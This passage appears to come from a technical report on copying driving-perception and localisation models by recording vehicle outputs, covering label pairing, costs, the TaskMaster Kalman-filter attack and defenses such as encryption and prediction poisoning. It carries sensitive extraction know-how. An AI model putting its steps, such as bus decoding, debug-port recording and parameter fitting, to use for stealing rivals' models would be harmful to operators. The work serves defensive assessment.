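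To train a detector, the harvester needs each label together with its image. The entry (pedestrian, (412, 260, 38, 96), 0.91) gives a person's position in one frame, but a detector can't learn what people look like from it without that frame. Street images are easy to find in public datasets, but the harvester needs the frame each label came from, and pairing them can go wrong in several ways.

One problem is the delay between an image and its label. Detection and transmission take time, so a label reaches the recorder after the camera has captured later frames. Suppose the harvester's camera has about 25 pixels per degree of view, and the car turns at a junction at 20 degrees per second. The scene then moves across the image at 500 pixels per second. If the harvester pairs a label with an image that is one frame late, or 1/30 of a second, the box is 17 pixels off. For a pedestrian 38 pixels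 wide, the intersection over union (IoU) is (38 − 17) / (38 + 17) = 0.38, which counts as a miss at the usual threshold of 0.5. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the box is 50 pixels off and doesn't touch the pedestrian. A harvester can correct a constant delay by shifting the labels in time until they best fit the objects that a free detector finds in the video. A delay that varies with the load on the car's computers is harder to correct.

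The harvester's camera is also in a different place from the car's. If the two cameras are parallel, have the same lens and are 20 centimetres apart, every copied box is off by 20 centimetres at the object, whatever the object's distance. The box's IoU is then 40 / 80 = 0.5 for a pedestrian 60 centimetres wide and 160 / 200 = 0.8 for a car 180 centimetres wide. The harvester can calculate the right position if the output includes the object's distance, and otherwise has to estimate the position.

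Many systems also track objects from frame to frame and output the smoothed tracks instead of the raw detections. A tracker typically waits a few frames before reporting a new object, and keeps reporting an object briefly after it disappears. The harvester may therefore record a clear image of a child stepping into the road with no label for the child, and later an image of a parked van with a label for the child now hidden behind it. Training on these examples teaches the substitute to overlook visible children and to report children where none are visible.

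A display adds a further problem because its designers choose what the driver sees. They may leave out distant cars or people on the far pavement. A substitute trained on the full image learns to treat these objects as background, as it does objects that the operator's detector missed. The harvester can't tell the two cases apart, but can limit the harm by training only on the part of the road that the display covers reliably.

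Yoo, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning 3D Perception from Others' Predictions*, measured how much bad pairing costs. In their scenario, a car trains its detector on boxes that another car nearby shares willingly. This is the closest published experiment to harvesting messages between vehicles, although both cars used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and not cameras. The recordings came from two cars driving within 100 metres of each other. One car's detector supplied labels for about 4,500 moments, and the team trained a detector for the second car on its own laser scans with various versions of those labels:

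| Labels used to train the second car's detector | Average precision at IoU 0.5 | Average precision at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First car's detector outputs, unchanged | 22.0 | 4.2 |
| Human labels made for the first car, unchanged | 19.6 | 3.7 |
| First car's outputs with corrected positions | 38.0 | 22.9 |
| The same, plus a second round of training | 56.5 | 32.6 |
| Human labels made for the second car | 58.4 | 36.3 |

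In the first two rows, human labels from the first car's viewpoint worked no better than its detector's outputs, so the detector's mistakes were not the main problem. The boxes were in the wrong place or belonged to objects that the second car couldn't see. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels 2.7 metres during a 0.1-second delay, and Yoo and colleagues found that an error of half a metre both forwards and sideways can reduce the IoU from 1 to 0.3.

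The repair required people to label only 40 frames, less than 1% of the training data. The team used these frames to train a small network that tries many positions around each received box and picks the best. They then trained the detector on moments when the cars were within 40 metres of each other, and used it to relabel all the frames for a second round of training. A harvester could do the same. However, the experiment covered only vehicles, not pedestrians or cyclists, which are smaller and so more sensitive to errors in position.

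The shared boxes also helped less when a car already had a detector. Yoo and colleagues started with a detector trained in a simulator and reached 58.0 by using it to label the car's own scans, and 60.8 when they added the other car's boxes.

### Watching compared with asking

An observer collects the kind of data the system was built for. The scenes are real roads seen from the right height, so the observer doesn't waste effort on pictures in which the system detects nothing, or depend on public photographs resembling the operator's training images. The observer also faces no query limit and has no account that the operator could suspend.

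*Emerging AI Security Threats for Autonomous Cars* (Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues, 2021) argues that attackers who observe a car get large amounts of data at no cost, and so can make highly accurate copies. That leaves out the cost of the cars, the drivers and the work of pairing inputs with outputs. The experiments don't test the argument, because they used artificial inputs to models in a laboratory. The copy of a pedestrian detector reached an IoU of 85.7%, compared with 96.1% for the original. A copy of a traffic-sign classifier, made with images of random square blobs, had the right sign among its top five answers in 91.7% of cases. Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues develop AIShield, Bosch's security product for AI models.

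The observer's main disadvantage is having to wait for rare cases. A harvester with query access who notices that the substitute confuses e-scooter riders with pedestrians can send 1,000 pictures of e-scooters the same afternoon. If a car encounters one e-scooter in 10 hours of driving, an observer needs 10,000 hours of driving to record 1,000 of them. The observer can find some classes faster by driving past schools or at night, and could stage scenes on a private road. The observer can also rank the recorded frames with an uncertainty score like MEAOD's and keep the most informative ones, but this only selects from what the cars have already encountered.

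### How much of the footage is useful

Suppose a harvester fits recorders to 50 of the invented cars, and people drive each car for 2 hours a day over 30 days. The recorders capture 50 × 2 × 30 = 3,000 hours of driving. At 30 frames per second, that is 3,000 × 3,600 × 30 = 324 million frames. The BDD100K training set has about 4,600 times fewer images, but most of the recorded frames are nearly identical to the one before.

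Developers who record their own footage also end up with many nearly identical frames. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) recorded 10 frames a second but kept only 2, because frames 0.1 seconds apart hardly differ. This reduced 849,795 images to 156,345. If the harvester in the example keeps one frame every 2 seconds, 5.4 million frames remain, with about 43 million labelled boxes. Human annotators would charge about $1.6 million to label that many boxes at $0.036 each. At 200 kilobytes per image, the whole collection takes up about one terabyte, which is easy to store.

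The useful number is smaller still, partly because cars spend much of their time standing at lights. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that also process language, describes a way to thin out such stretches. The method compares the model's internal representations of neighbouring frames and keeps roughly the square root of the number of frames in each near-identical run, so 100 frames of waiting become about 10. This shortened the training set by about 15%.

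Moving cars also record repetitive footage. A harvester's car that follows the same lorry for 5 minutes yields 150 selected frames with that lorry in them. Commuters also take the same route every day. The 50 cars cover at most 100 hours of new road on the first day, and if they repeat their routes, the other 29 days add mainly different traffic, light and weather. *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) removed up to 40% of nuPlan, a large driving dataset, without making the trained models worse. But it selected the data to keep by the variety of the vehicles' paths, so the figure may not apply to object detection.

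Surplus labels can make a detector less accurate. When a car's cameras have overlapping views, the same object gets a label in each. Zhou, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving*, removed the less complete of these duplicate labels and retrained a detector. In three overlapping areas of one dataset, its mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 0.66 to 0.70, from 0.64 to 0.67 and from 0.53 to 0.55. On a second dataset, removing 4.1% to 8.6% of the labels left the score at about 0.64.

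These percentages come from different tasks and overlap, so multiplying them would be wrong. A cautious lower estimate takes one labelled frame from every 40 seconds, as Yu and colleagues did for BDD100K. The 3,000 hours then yield 270,000 frames and about 2.2 million boxes, which annotators would label for about $78,000. For common objects such as cars, the useful number of boxes is probably closer to 2.2 million than to 43 million. The harvester would keep more frames of anything rare, because a wheelchair user who crosses the road in 6 seconds may not appear again for weeks.

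### TaskMaster and the 25-second copy

The most thorough published test of copying a driving component by observation involved localisation, the calculation of the car's own position. *Play the Imitation Game* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes TaskMaster, an attack that targets an error-state Kalman filter. This component combines data from satellite positioning, lidar and motion sensors into a single estimate of the car's position, speed and orientation.

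A Kalman filter alternates between predicting and correcting. It predicts the new position from the car's movement, and when a sensor reports a position, it moves its estimate part of the way towards the report. In one dimension, the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction),  with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the filter's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and R is the variance that the engineers expect in the sensor's readings. If the filter predicts 100 metres, the satellite receiver reports 103 and the filter settles on 101, then K is 1/3 and R must be twice P. An observer who sees these three numbers can therefore learn how R, a secret setting, compares with P from a single measurement. A real filter is harder to solve because P is hidden and constantly changes, partly because of Q, another group of settings that describe how much the prediction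 step can be trusted.

These settings are valuable. An engineer who worked on the filter in Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, told the researchers that a specialised team needed more than six months to tune it. Baidu publishes most of Apollo's code but keeps this module closed. The researchers spent five weeks trying to extract the settings from the program file, without success.

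TaskMaster instead works from the filter's inputs and outputs. The filter's secret settings consist of 252 numbers, but known properties of the sensors and the equations leave only 13 to find. The attack starts with guesses for these 13, runs its own filter on the observed sensor data and compares the result with the target's output. It adjusts the guesses to reduce the difference and repeats the process up to 200 times. It trained on 1,000 consecutive readings, about 25 seconds of driving, and took just under four hours on a computer with one graphics card.

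Zhang, Shen and colleagues considered harvesters with three levels of access and attacked two filters, one that they had written themselves from a published description and the one in Apollo. The table gives the typical distance between the copy's estimates and the target's on drives that played no part in the training:

| What the harvester observes | Researchers' own filter | Apollo's filter |
|---|---|---|
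| Sensor data and the filter's output, from taps inside the car | 0.03–0.09 m | 0.37–1.18 m |
| Sensor data and the commands for steering, throttle and brakes | 0.01–0.04 m | 0.62–1.26 m |
| Rough estimates of both, from a car driving behind | 0.58–5.67 m | 1.26–3.07 m |

In the second and third cases, the harvester can't see the filter's output and has to infer it from how the car steers and accelerates. The team did this by attaching an imitation of the car's control software to its copy and comparing the resulting commands.

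The paper's headline claim of "centimeter-level accuracy" applies only to the researchers' own filter, whose structure they knew exactly. Apollo's filter includes steps they could not reproduce. Baidu reports an accuracy of about 5 centimetres for it, so a copy that is off by half a metre or more is not accurate enough to drive a car. It would still save a rival some work. Before any copying, the researchers' own filter differed from Apollo's by an average of 8.6 metres, while a copy made from the steering, throttle and brake commands differed by about 1 metre. The result also depended on the starting guesses, and a poor guess for the sensor settings raised the error to 5.6 metres.

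For these tests, the team fed recorded sensor data into both filters instead of using a moving car, and simulated the car behind by adding random errors. It used 5 of the 31 available recordings because the two filters did not work reliably on the others.

A detector would take longer to copy than the filter did. The attacker knew the filter's equations and had only 13 numbers to find, and almost every sensor reading carries information about some of them. The copy of the researchers' own filter was off by 0.59 metres after 100 readings and by 0.03 metres after 1,000, and more data hardly helped after that. Settings learned in a city centre also worked on a motorway, because the same 13 numbers apply everywhere. Even a small detector has millions of parameters, and the harvester usually doesn't know its architecture. In 25 seconds, the invented car produces 750 frames of a single street,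 with about 6,000 boxes around perhaps a few dozen different objects. Boxes around cars provide very little information about how the detector recognises a cyclist, however many there are.

TaskMaster suggests a greater risk to other parts of the driving software than to perception. Short recordings, possibly made from outside the vehicle, may be enough to recover any component with a known structure and a few carefully tuned numbers, such as the rule that sets the distance to the car ahead.

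### Evidence of harvesting from real vehicles

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a company training its perception system on outputs recorded from a rival's vehicles. Mobileye's disputes with its customers sometimes involve related issues, but the reports of them contain no such allegation.

The evidence is indirect. *Vehicle Data Protection* and the Bosch engineers both name the threat, so people in the industry consider it realistic enough to design countermeasures. However, Gupta and Passerone's list of extraction methods has no separate entry for recording ordinary outputs. Wang and colleagues showed that outsiders can record part of a production car's outputs together with video, and Yoo and colleagues showed that one car's boxes can train another's detector. No published experiment appears to have combined the two by training a camera-based detector on outputs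 recorded from a car on the market.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody copies systems this way. Anthropic could count the exchanges in the campaigns against its language model because every request passed through its servers, but an operator would have no record of a customer using a recorder in a rented car. Harvesting may also be rare because pairing is troublesome and cheap labels are available elsewhere. Public information does not show which explanation is right, but an operator can test how exposed its own product is by fitting a recorder to one of its cars and training a substitute on a few weeks of driving, using only what a customer could reach.

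## Judging whether harvested labels are worth having

A rival who wants labelled road images can harvest them, pay annotators, download a public dataset or run a free vision model. Harvesting is worthwhile only if it gives better labels for the money than the alternatives.

### What each source of labels costs

The comparison here extends a formula that Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, use for classifiers:

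cost = N · (a + l + q) + T

N is the number of images. For each image, a is the price of obtaining it, l the price of labelling it and q the price of checking the labels. T is the cost of training. Shafran and colleagues count only N, a and l.

The 50 hypothetical cars recorded about 270,000 useful frames with 2.16 million boxes. A rival who needs fresh footage has to pay for the driving wherever the labels come from, so the driving cost, a, mostly cancels out of the comparison. Public datasets are the exception because they include the images.

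The price of human labels varies widely. *How Much Do Image Annotation Services Cost?*, written by Admon W. for BasicAI, which itself sells labelling, compares more than 30 suppliers. Published prices for simple boxes are mostly between 1.5 and 10 cents, but prices in the wider market go up to $1. Much of the difference comes from how fast annotators work. At $6 an hour, a box costs 2 cents if the annotator draws 300 acceptable boxes an hour, and 10 cents if they draw 60. Prices in Label Your Data's *Data Annotation Pricing* start at 2 cents. AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* lists 14 rates that customers of Amazon's cloud division can offer crowd workers for a bounding-box task, ranging from 3.6 cents, the figure Griffin and colleagues assumed, to $1.20.

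Cloud vision services cost far less. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists $2.25 per 1,000 images for locating objects, after 1,000 free images a month. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API pricing* lists 17 cents a minute for tracking objects in video, or $10.20 for an hour of driving. Processing only the 90 useful frames from that hour as still images would cost 20 cents.

Machine labels need checking. If a person paid $6 an hour spends 10 seconds on each of the 270,000 frames, checking takes 750 hours and costs $4,500. Ten seconds is enough to delete obvious mistakes, but not to draw every missing box. Training costs the same whatever the source of the labels. Li and colleagues' road copies needed 56 hours of graphics-card time for 10,000 images. If the time grows in proportion, 270,000 images need about 1,500 hours, which costs about $1,400 at the $0.93 an hour that Griffin and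 colleagues quote for renting a card.

| Source of labels | Labels | Checking | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, 2 to 10 cents a box | $43,000 to $216,000 | Often included | Instructions, management |
| Google's cloud service | $605 | $4,500 | Translating its classes into the rival's |
| Free vision model | About $1 | $4,500 | Writing and testing prompts |
| Recording the operator's cars | $0 | $4,500 | Recorders, access to the cars, decoding, pairing |
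| Public dataset, with fewer images | $0 | $0 | Fixed classes, sometimes no commercial use |

Human labels would cost $78,000 at 3.6 cents a box. Recorded labels save about $73,000 of that before other costs, but a few months of engineering time to decode the messages and pair them with video could use up the savings. Harvesting is more worthwhile at higher volumes, because the engineering costs about the same for ten times as much footage.

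A harvester who uses an online interface doesn't have to match labels to images. Human labels cost 3.6 cents a box, and to make its labels equally expensive, an operator would have to charge 29 cents an image, about 130 times Google's price. Price alone therefore won't deter harvesters if the interface is affordable for ordinary customers.

### When the target supplies only labels

Shafran and colleagues argue that a common assumption in papers on model extraction, that the harvester saves on both images and labels, is often wrong. A harvester who wants to send few queries needs images like those the operator trained on, and collecting them costs about as much as it cost the operator. Without such images, the harvester needs a huge number of queries. A harvester who has suitable images uses the target only as a "labeling oracle", a service that labels them, and annotation companies sell the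 same service.

Labeling the 60,000 tiny pictures in CIFAR-10 would cost $2,400 at Amazon's price. The data-free attack by Truong and colleagues sends 20 million generated images, so it saves money only if each query costs less than 0.012 cents. At the rates in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, 20 million images in one month would cost $13,200, even with volume discounts. A harvester who already has 3,000 suitable pictures could pay up to 80 cents per label and break even.

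That second figure makes harvesting look more worthwhile than it is, because a copy trained on so few images is worse than the target. With 10% of the target's training images, the copy was 79.2% accurate, while the target was 95.5% accurate. With half of the images, the copy's accuracy rose to 92.1%, but the break-even price is then only 8 cents.

Shafran and colleagues also measured how much unsuitable pictures from elsewhere help. Adding them improved the copy by up to 50% when the harvester had 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% when it had half of them. The team then altered the target to give plausible but wrong answers whenever its confidence was low, as it often is with unsuitable pictures. This removed much of the benefit of the extra pictures and left some copies worse than they would have been without them.

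The team also trained copies on the same pictures with three kinds of label: the target's full probabilities, its bare class labels and the original human labels. The copies were almost equally accurate and learned equally fast. Full probabilities mainly helped harvesters who had few suitable images. With 1% of the training images plus random noise pictures, using full probabilities raised accuracy from 26.4% to 47.2%. With 10%, accuracy rose only from 81.3% to 82.6%.

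This test has a weakness because the harvester's pictures came from the target's own training set. A network usually reproduces the labels of its training images almost perfectly, so the target's answers were close to the human labels. The target would make more mistakes on new pictures, which would make harvested labels worth less than human ones.

### Published successes that look larger than they are

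It is hard to tell from the literature whether an attack would save a rival money. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 attacks on image classifiers into 24 groups by what the harvester knows and receives, and only attacks in the same group can be compared fairly. The largest group has at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the groups are empty. Even within a group, a fair comparison requires researchers to use the same test images and report the target's accuracy and the number of queries.

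Several habits inflate the results. All but two of the 47 papers test on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small pictures of digits and clothing. One attack that uses noise works on digits but fails on CIFAR-10. In 29 papers, the authors don't say whether the copy started from a pre-trained network. The harvester's images may also overlap with the target's training data, and authors may not count queries used only to decide when to stop training.

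The number of queries is often unrealistic too. Data-free attacks typically need more than 100 queries for each image in the target's training set. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed models in which most allowed no queries. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, and some models allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries. Some researchers who attacked commercial services report the cost of the queries, but not the cost of training or of finding good settings.

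By these standards, Li's 80% on road scenes and Zhang's 93% on everyday photographs don't show which detector attack is better, because the harvesters had different images and the targets had different tasks.

### Driving data as a test of the argument

Shafran and colleagues studied classifiers, but their point about images applies even more strongly to road detectors, which return empty lists for unsuitable pictures. Their point about labels is weaker for driving, because the labels cost more. A class label for a CIFAR-10 picture costs about 4 cents, while the boxes in an average BDD100K still image cost about 66 cents at Griffin's price. Shafran and colleagues make an exception for fields such as medicine, where labels are expensive and harvesting may be the cheapest source. Three-dimensional boxes may also qualify. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*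 (2026), drawing them on laser scans is among the most expensive labelling tasks in computer vision, and the work has to be redone for each new sensor arrangement, city or class list.

Free vision models are the harvester's cheapest alternative, so the quality of their labels matters most. Griffin and colleagues trained the same small detector on BDD100K's images with human labels and with labels from three free models. The detector reached an mAP of 0.434 with human labels and at most 0.298 with free ones, both at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The table gives average precision for some of the classes, using the best of nine sets of free labels in each row:

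| Class | Human labels | Best free labels | Free ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.739 | 0.607 | 82% |
| Person | 0.511 | 0.427 | 84% |
| Bus | 0.528 | 0.448 | 85% |
| Traffic light | 0.501 | 0.365 | 73% |
| Bicycle | 0.333 | 0.251 | 75% |
| Rider | 0.313 | 0.044 | 14% |
| Motorcycle | 0.320 | 0.044 | 14% |

Free labels are a tolerable substitute when the objects are cars or pedestrians, but they are almost useless for riders and motorcycles. Prompt wording may explain part of the failure. The free models try to detect whatever a text prompt names, and "rider" is ambiguous, so Griffin and colleagues suggest more descriptive prompts.

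At one of its best settings, a free model found 51% of the boxes that annotators had drawn. It tended to miss small and half-hidden objects in heavy traffic. If it found the same share for the hypothetical cars, it would miss about 1.05 million boxes, which annotators would charge $38,000 to draw at 3.6 cents each. Complete harvested labels would therefore add about half as much value as the comparison with annotators alone suggests. Their actual value could be higher, because difficult boxes take longer to draw, or lower, because the operator's detector misses some of the same objects.

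For rare events, finding the relevant frames takes more work than drawing boxes on them. A harvester who has recorded a good system's outputs over 3,000 hours of driving can search them for every frame in which the system reported a wheelchair user. A free model that recognises wheelchair users can do the same search, so the target's outputs are more useful only for objects that free models recognise poorly.

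### What open vision models can label now

Griffin's free models date from 2025 or earlier. More recent work suggests that open models are good at naming everyday objects but weaker at measuring them and at handling unusual views.

For *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026), a person checked about 4,000 automatically labelled objects in 100 images. The labels were correct for 72% of the objects overall and 82% of those in images from nuScenes, a driving dataset. Each label marks a point on the object rather than a box around it, and the check did not count objects the model had missed.

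The 2026 paper on 3D detection tested how well general models find road users in nuScenes without training on labelled boxes. With camera images alone, the method reached an mAP of 0.183 under the benchmark's rules. Laser measurements raised this to 0.298, and box shapes from a conventionally trained detector raised it to 0.413. The method found the same objects in the images each time, so much of the weakness comes from judging position and size. An operator's distance estimates are therefore harder to replace than its class names, unless the rival has its own laser scanner.

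Results are much worse on specialised images. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) tested SAM 3, an open model from Meta, on aerial photographs with 20 classes. Its mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 0.168, less than one percentage point above the next-best open model. So an operator whose system inspects roofs from a drone has more to lose from harvesting than one whose system finds cars on a motorway.

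A rival can also combine free models with human annotators. In *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026), annotators judge the class of selected objects proposed by a model, at an estimated cost well below that of fully manual labelling. Admon W. warns, however, that weak suggestions can add correction work and influence the annotators' judgement. With this combination, a rival has little reason to harvest labels for common road users seen by a camera.

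### What a substitute inherits

Training averages over many examples, so a substitute tends to copy the target's systematic errors and lose some of its random ones. If the operator's detector misses one cyclist in five at random, the substitute ideally learns to report any cyclist with a confidence of about 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, it then finds all of them, including those the detector misses. But if the missed cyclists are the ones in dark clothes at night, the substitute learns to miss them too. Real misses often follow such a pattern, because the same conditions repeatedly make objects hard to see.

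Griffin and colleagues found that some of the free models they used put no boxes on riders at all, and that detectors trained on labels from one of these models, YOLO-World, scored 0.000 on that class. They also found that missing boxes did more harm than false ones. On the VOC photographs, keeping only YOLO-World's most confident boxes raised the share of correct boxes from 60% to 94%, but the share of real objects with a box fell from 89% to 56%, and the trained detector's mAP fell from 0.715 to 0.612.

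The substitute also adopts the target's definitions. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) uses a vision-language model to estimate the factory dimensions of vehicles. Its width and height estimates are nearly always smaller than the labels in a public dataset from Waymo, which may include side mirrors and antennas. Both conventions are reasonable, but if a rival harvests labels that exclude mirrors and its planning software expects them inside the box, its vehicles could leave too little room when passing a lorry. The substitute also copies the operator's choices about whether a parked bicycle counts as a vehicle, or a person on a scooter as a pedestrian.

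Human annotators also miss objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) finds that missing boxes are the main source of label errors in every dataset it examines, and that detectors' scores depend strongly on label quality. If a substitute finds a cyclist the annotators overlooked, the test counts the detection as a false alarm. An operator comparing its system with a copy should therefore check a sample of the disagreements by eye.

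Besides averaging out random errors, a harvester can improve on the target in several ways. A car's detector must return results within a fraction of a second, whereas the harvester can process recordings slowly and use later frames to label a child who was half hidden in earlier ones. The harvester can also train a larger network. On COCO, Griffin and colleagues' larger detector scored 0.538 with free labels, while the smaller one scored 0.496 with human labels.

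A second source of labels can fill gaps. If the target misses 10% of objects and a free model misses 49%, together they miss only about 5%, provided their misses are unrelated. In practice the overlap is greater because both tend to miss small and hidden objects. A modest set of human labels for weak classes is more reliable, but the harvester must first identify those classes.

### Motives other than cheap labels

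A company may record a rival's outputs to measure how good the rival's system is. This takes far less data than training. To estimate a miss rate of around 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the company needs about 1,800 different pedestrians, which a few days of city driving can supply. It needs the rival's own outputs for this, because free labels don't show how the rival's system behaves.

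The company can also use the outputs to improve its own detector without training on most of them, by running both systems on the same road and having people examine the frames where the outputs differ. Its engineers may learn more from a few thousand disagreements than from millions of boxes on which the systems agree.

Attackers have other uses for a copy. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists analysing it offline, adapting it for harmful purposes and using it to prepare attacks that reveal information about the training data, all without the original service's access controls. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* links copied driving models to altered traffic signs. A free detector can't replace a copy here, because this purpose requires fidelity to the original model.

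Customers may want to stop paying for each image. Sending Google Cloud one image a second from a camera costs about $5,800 a month at the listed price. A customer who trains a substitute on the service's answers then pays mainly for computing. An open model would also end the fees, so copying makes sense only when the service is noticeably better than open models at the customer's task.

### Finding the outputs a rival cannot get cheaply

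An operator can estimate the value of its outputs using a few thousand of its own images, preferably from ordinary use with carefully checked human labels.

1. List every field that leaves the product through each channel, such as class, box, distance, speed and confidence score. Treat each object class separately.
2. Label the same images with two or three current open models and one cloud service. Spend a day on the prompts, since a rival would.
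3. For each class, count the objects that the operator's system labels correctly and the alternatives miss. For distance and speed, compare the size of the errors.
4. Scale the count up to what a harvester could collect, and price it. Suppose the invented cars record 10,000 motorcyclists, of whom the operator's system finds 9,000 and a free model 2,000 of the same ones. The harvester gains 7,000 boxes, worth $700 at 10 cents each, plus up to $4,500 for the search through 270,000 frames that people would otherwise have to make.
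5. Subtract the cost of recording, decoding and pairing for that channel. Protect the fields and classes that still have substantial value.
6. Judge benchmarking and attacks separately. A field that reveals when the system fails can be sensitive even if its value as a training label is zero.
7. Repeat the test when better open models appear, since each one lowers the value of some labels.

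## Showing less, or showing altered outputs

An operator who knows which outputs a rival can't easily get elsewhere can withhold them, show them in less detail or deliberately make them slightly wrong. Each option also affects honest users. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) consider rounding probabilities, returning only labels and adding random noise, and note that all three make copying less efficient but also make the model less useful.

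### Copies made from bare labels

The simplest way to show less is to return the answer without scores or probabilities. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) tested how well this protects classifiers of small images. Its simulated harvester trains an image generator alongside the copy. A bare label doesn't show how close the target came to a different answer, so the harvester improves the generator using its own copy in place of the target. It also steers the generator towards producing every class equally often.

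When the generator learned from photographs of unrelated things, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 92.1% accuracy, which is 96% of the target's 95.6%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the copy reached 72.8%, which is 93% of the target's 78.5%. When the generator learned from computer-drawn shapes instead, the copies reached 88% and 55% of their targets' accuracy. The attacks took 8 to 10 million queries, which would cost $8,000 to $10,000 at $1 per 1,000 images.

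With full probabilities and 20 million queries, the two CIFAR-10 copies reached 94.0% and 91.2%. Without the probabilities, the copies scored about 2 points lower with photographs and 7 points lower with drawn shapes, though the smaller number of queries may explain part of the drop.

Bare labels offer more protection when a model has many similar classes. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) repeated the Knockoff Nets attack with bare labels. The copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier lost 0.2 points of accuracy, while the copy of a classifier for 200 bird species lost up to 23.4. A road detector with 10 classes is closer to CIFAR-10 in this respect.

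The best evidence on detectors comes from Koda and Morikawa, whose simulated interface returns only classes and boxes. They trained copies on the target's answers and, for comparison, trained the same network on the same images with human labels. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, in percent:

| Images | Number used for the copy | Target | Copy from classes and boxes | Same network, human labels |
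|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 2,259 | 70.8 | 67.4 | 71.4 |
| Traffic lights and signs | 692 | 96.6 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| Pedestrians and riders | 450 | 37.4 | 31.6 | 30.5 |

On the two road datasets, the target's labels were as useful as human ones, even without confidence scores. The copies performed worse than the targets there, but so did the networks trained on human labels, which suggests that the gap came from using a smaller network and fewer images. The harvester's images came from the same datasets as the target's, which makes copying easier.

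Li and colleagues did give their harvester confidence scores, but neither team copied the same detector with and without them. These experiments therefore don't show how much protection an operator gains by withholding the scores. Withholding them clearly hurts customers, because a customer who would rather accept false alarms than miss a pedestrian needs the scores to choose a lower threshold.

### Rounded boxes, merged classes and delays

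Suppose an interface rounds the four numbers of each box to the nearest multiple of 8 pixels. For a pedestrian 38 pixels wide, each number is then wrong by at most 4 pixels, or about 10% of the width. *Robust Object Detection With Inaccurate Bounding Boxes* (2022) measured how errors of this kind affect training. The experiment shifted and resized every box in a VOC training set at random, by up to a fixed share of the object's width and height. It then trained one detector in the usual way and another with a method designed to tolerate bad boxes:

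| Largest error | mAP at IoU 0.5, usual training | mAP at IoU 0.5, tolerant training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | – |
| 10% | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| 30% | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 40% | 42.5 | 63.8 |

So rounding to multiples of 8 would hardly hinder a harvester. Rounding to multiples of 32 would cause errors of up to 42% of the pedestrian's width, but only 8% of the width of a 200-pixel-wide car, so it would mainly affect small objects. A harvester can also repair boxes with other models. *FMG-Det* (2025) uses a general model that outlines objects to help correct inaccurate boxes, although how well this works depends on the quality of the outlines.

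Such coarse rounding would also hurt honest users. If a customer estimates distance from the height of the box, and a pedestrian 30 metres away is 96 pixels tall, an error of up to 16 pixels could put the estimate anywhere between 26 and 36 metres. Much smaller changes affect customers who need precise boxes. *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* (2022) found that enlarging or shrinking a detector's boxes by one pixel lowered its mAP by about 4%, and by about 8% for small objects.

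An operator that merges classes might return "vehicle" for cars, buses and lorries. This protects little, because the harvester still gets the box around each object and needs a free model only to name what is inside. Merging makes more sense for classes that free models label badly, such as the riders and motorcycles in Griffin's experiment. But a customer who needs to distinguish cyclists from motorcyclists loses as much as the harvester does.

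Delaying the answer to an uploaded picture achieves nothing, because the harvester already has the picture. On a screen or data bus, only a delay that varies, for example between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds, would hinder a harvester much. But a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, so the driver would see a noticeably outdated picture.

### Encrypting vehicle buses and locking debug access

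Many cars authenticate messages on their data buses by attaching a code that proves where each message came from. Authentication prevents someone from forging a braking command but leaves the contents readable, so the operator has to encrypt an object list to hide it.

Encryption is easiest on automotive Ethernet, where network chips can encrypt traffic between neighbouring devices with the MACsec standard. Classic CAN messages are harder to encrypt because they hold only 8 bytes, while AES, the most common encryption method, works on 16-byte blocks. Engineers can use AES in a mode that keeps the message short, but the sender and receiver then have to keep a counter synchronised. A newer version of CAN has more room, with messages of up to 64 bytes.

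The harvester may own the car, and the car must contain the encryption key. The operator should therefore store keys in protected hardware and give each car its own. A harvester with 50 cars would then have to extract 50 keys, rather than one shared key that exposes the whole fleet. Encryption still doesn't hide what the car shows on its screen or how it drives.

Debug access deserves at least as much attention, because engineering software can often record camera images and object lists together, which saves a harvester from having to pair them. An operator can remove this function from production cars, or require a digital certificate that works for only one car and expires after a few days. The gateway that connects the diagnostic port to the rest of the car should also block object lists, since mechanics need fault codes and calibration results but rarely need a live list of detected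 objects.

### How prediction poisoning works

Orekondy and colleagues designed prediction poisoning for classifiers that return a probability for every class. The operator changes the probabilities slightly, choosing the change that most misdirects the training of a copy. Training proceeds in small steps, each of which moves the copy's parameters in a direction that depends on the answer it received. The operator looks for an answer that turns this direction as far as possible:

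maximise over ỹ:  ‖ Gᵀỹ / ‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy / ‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

subject to:  Σₖ |ỹₖ − yₖ| ≤ ε

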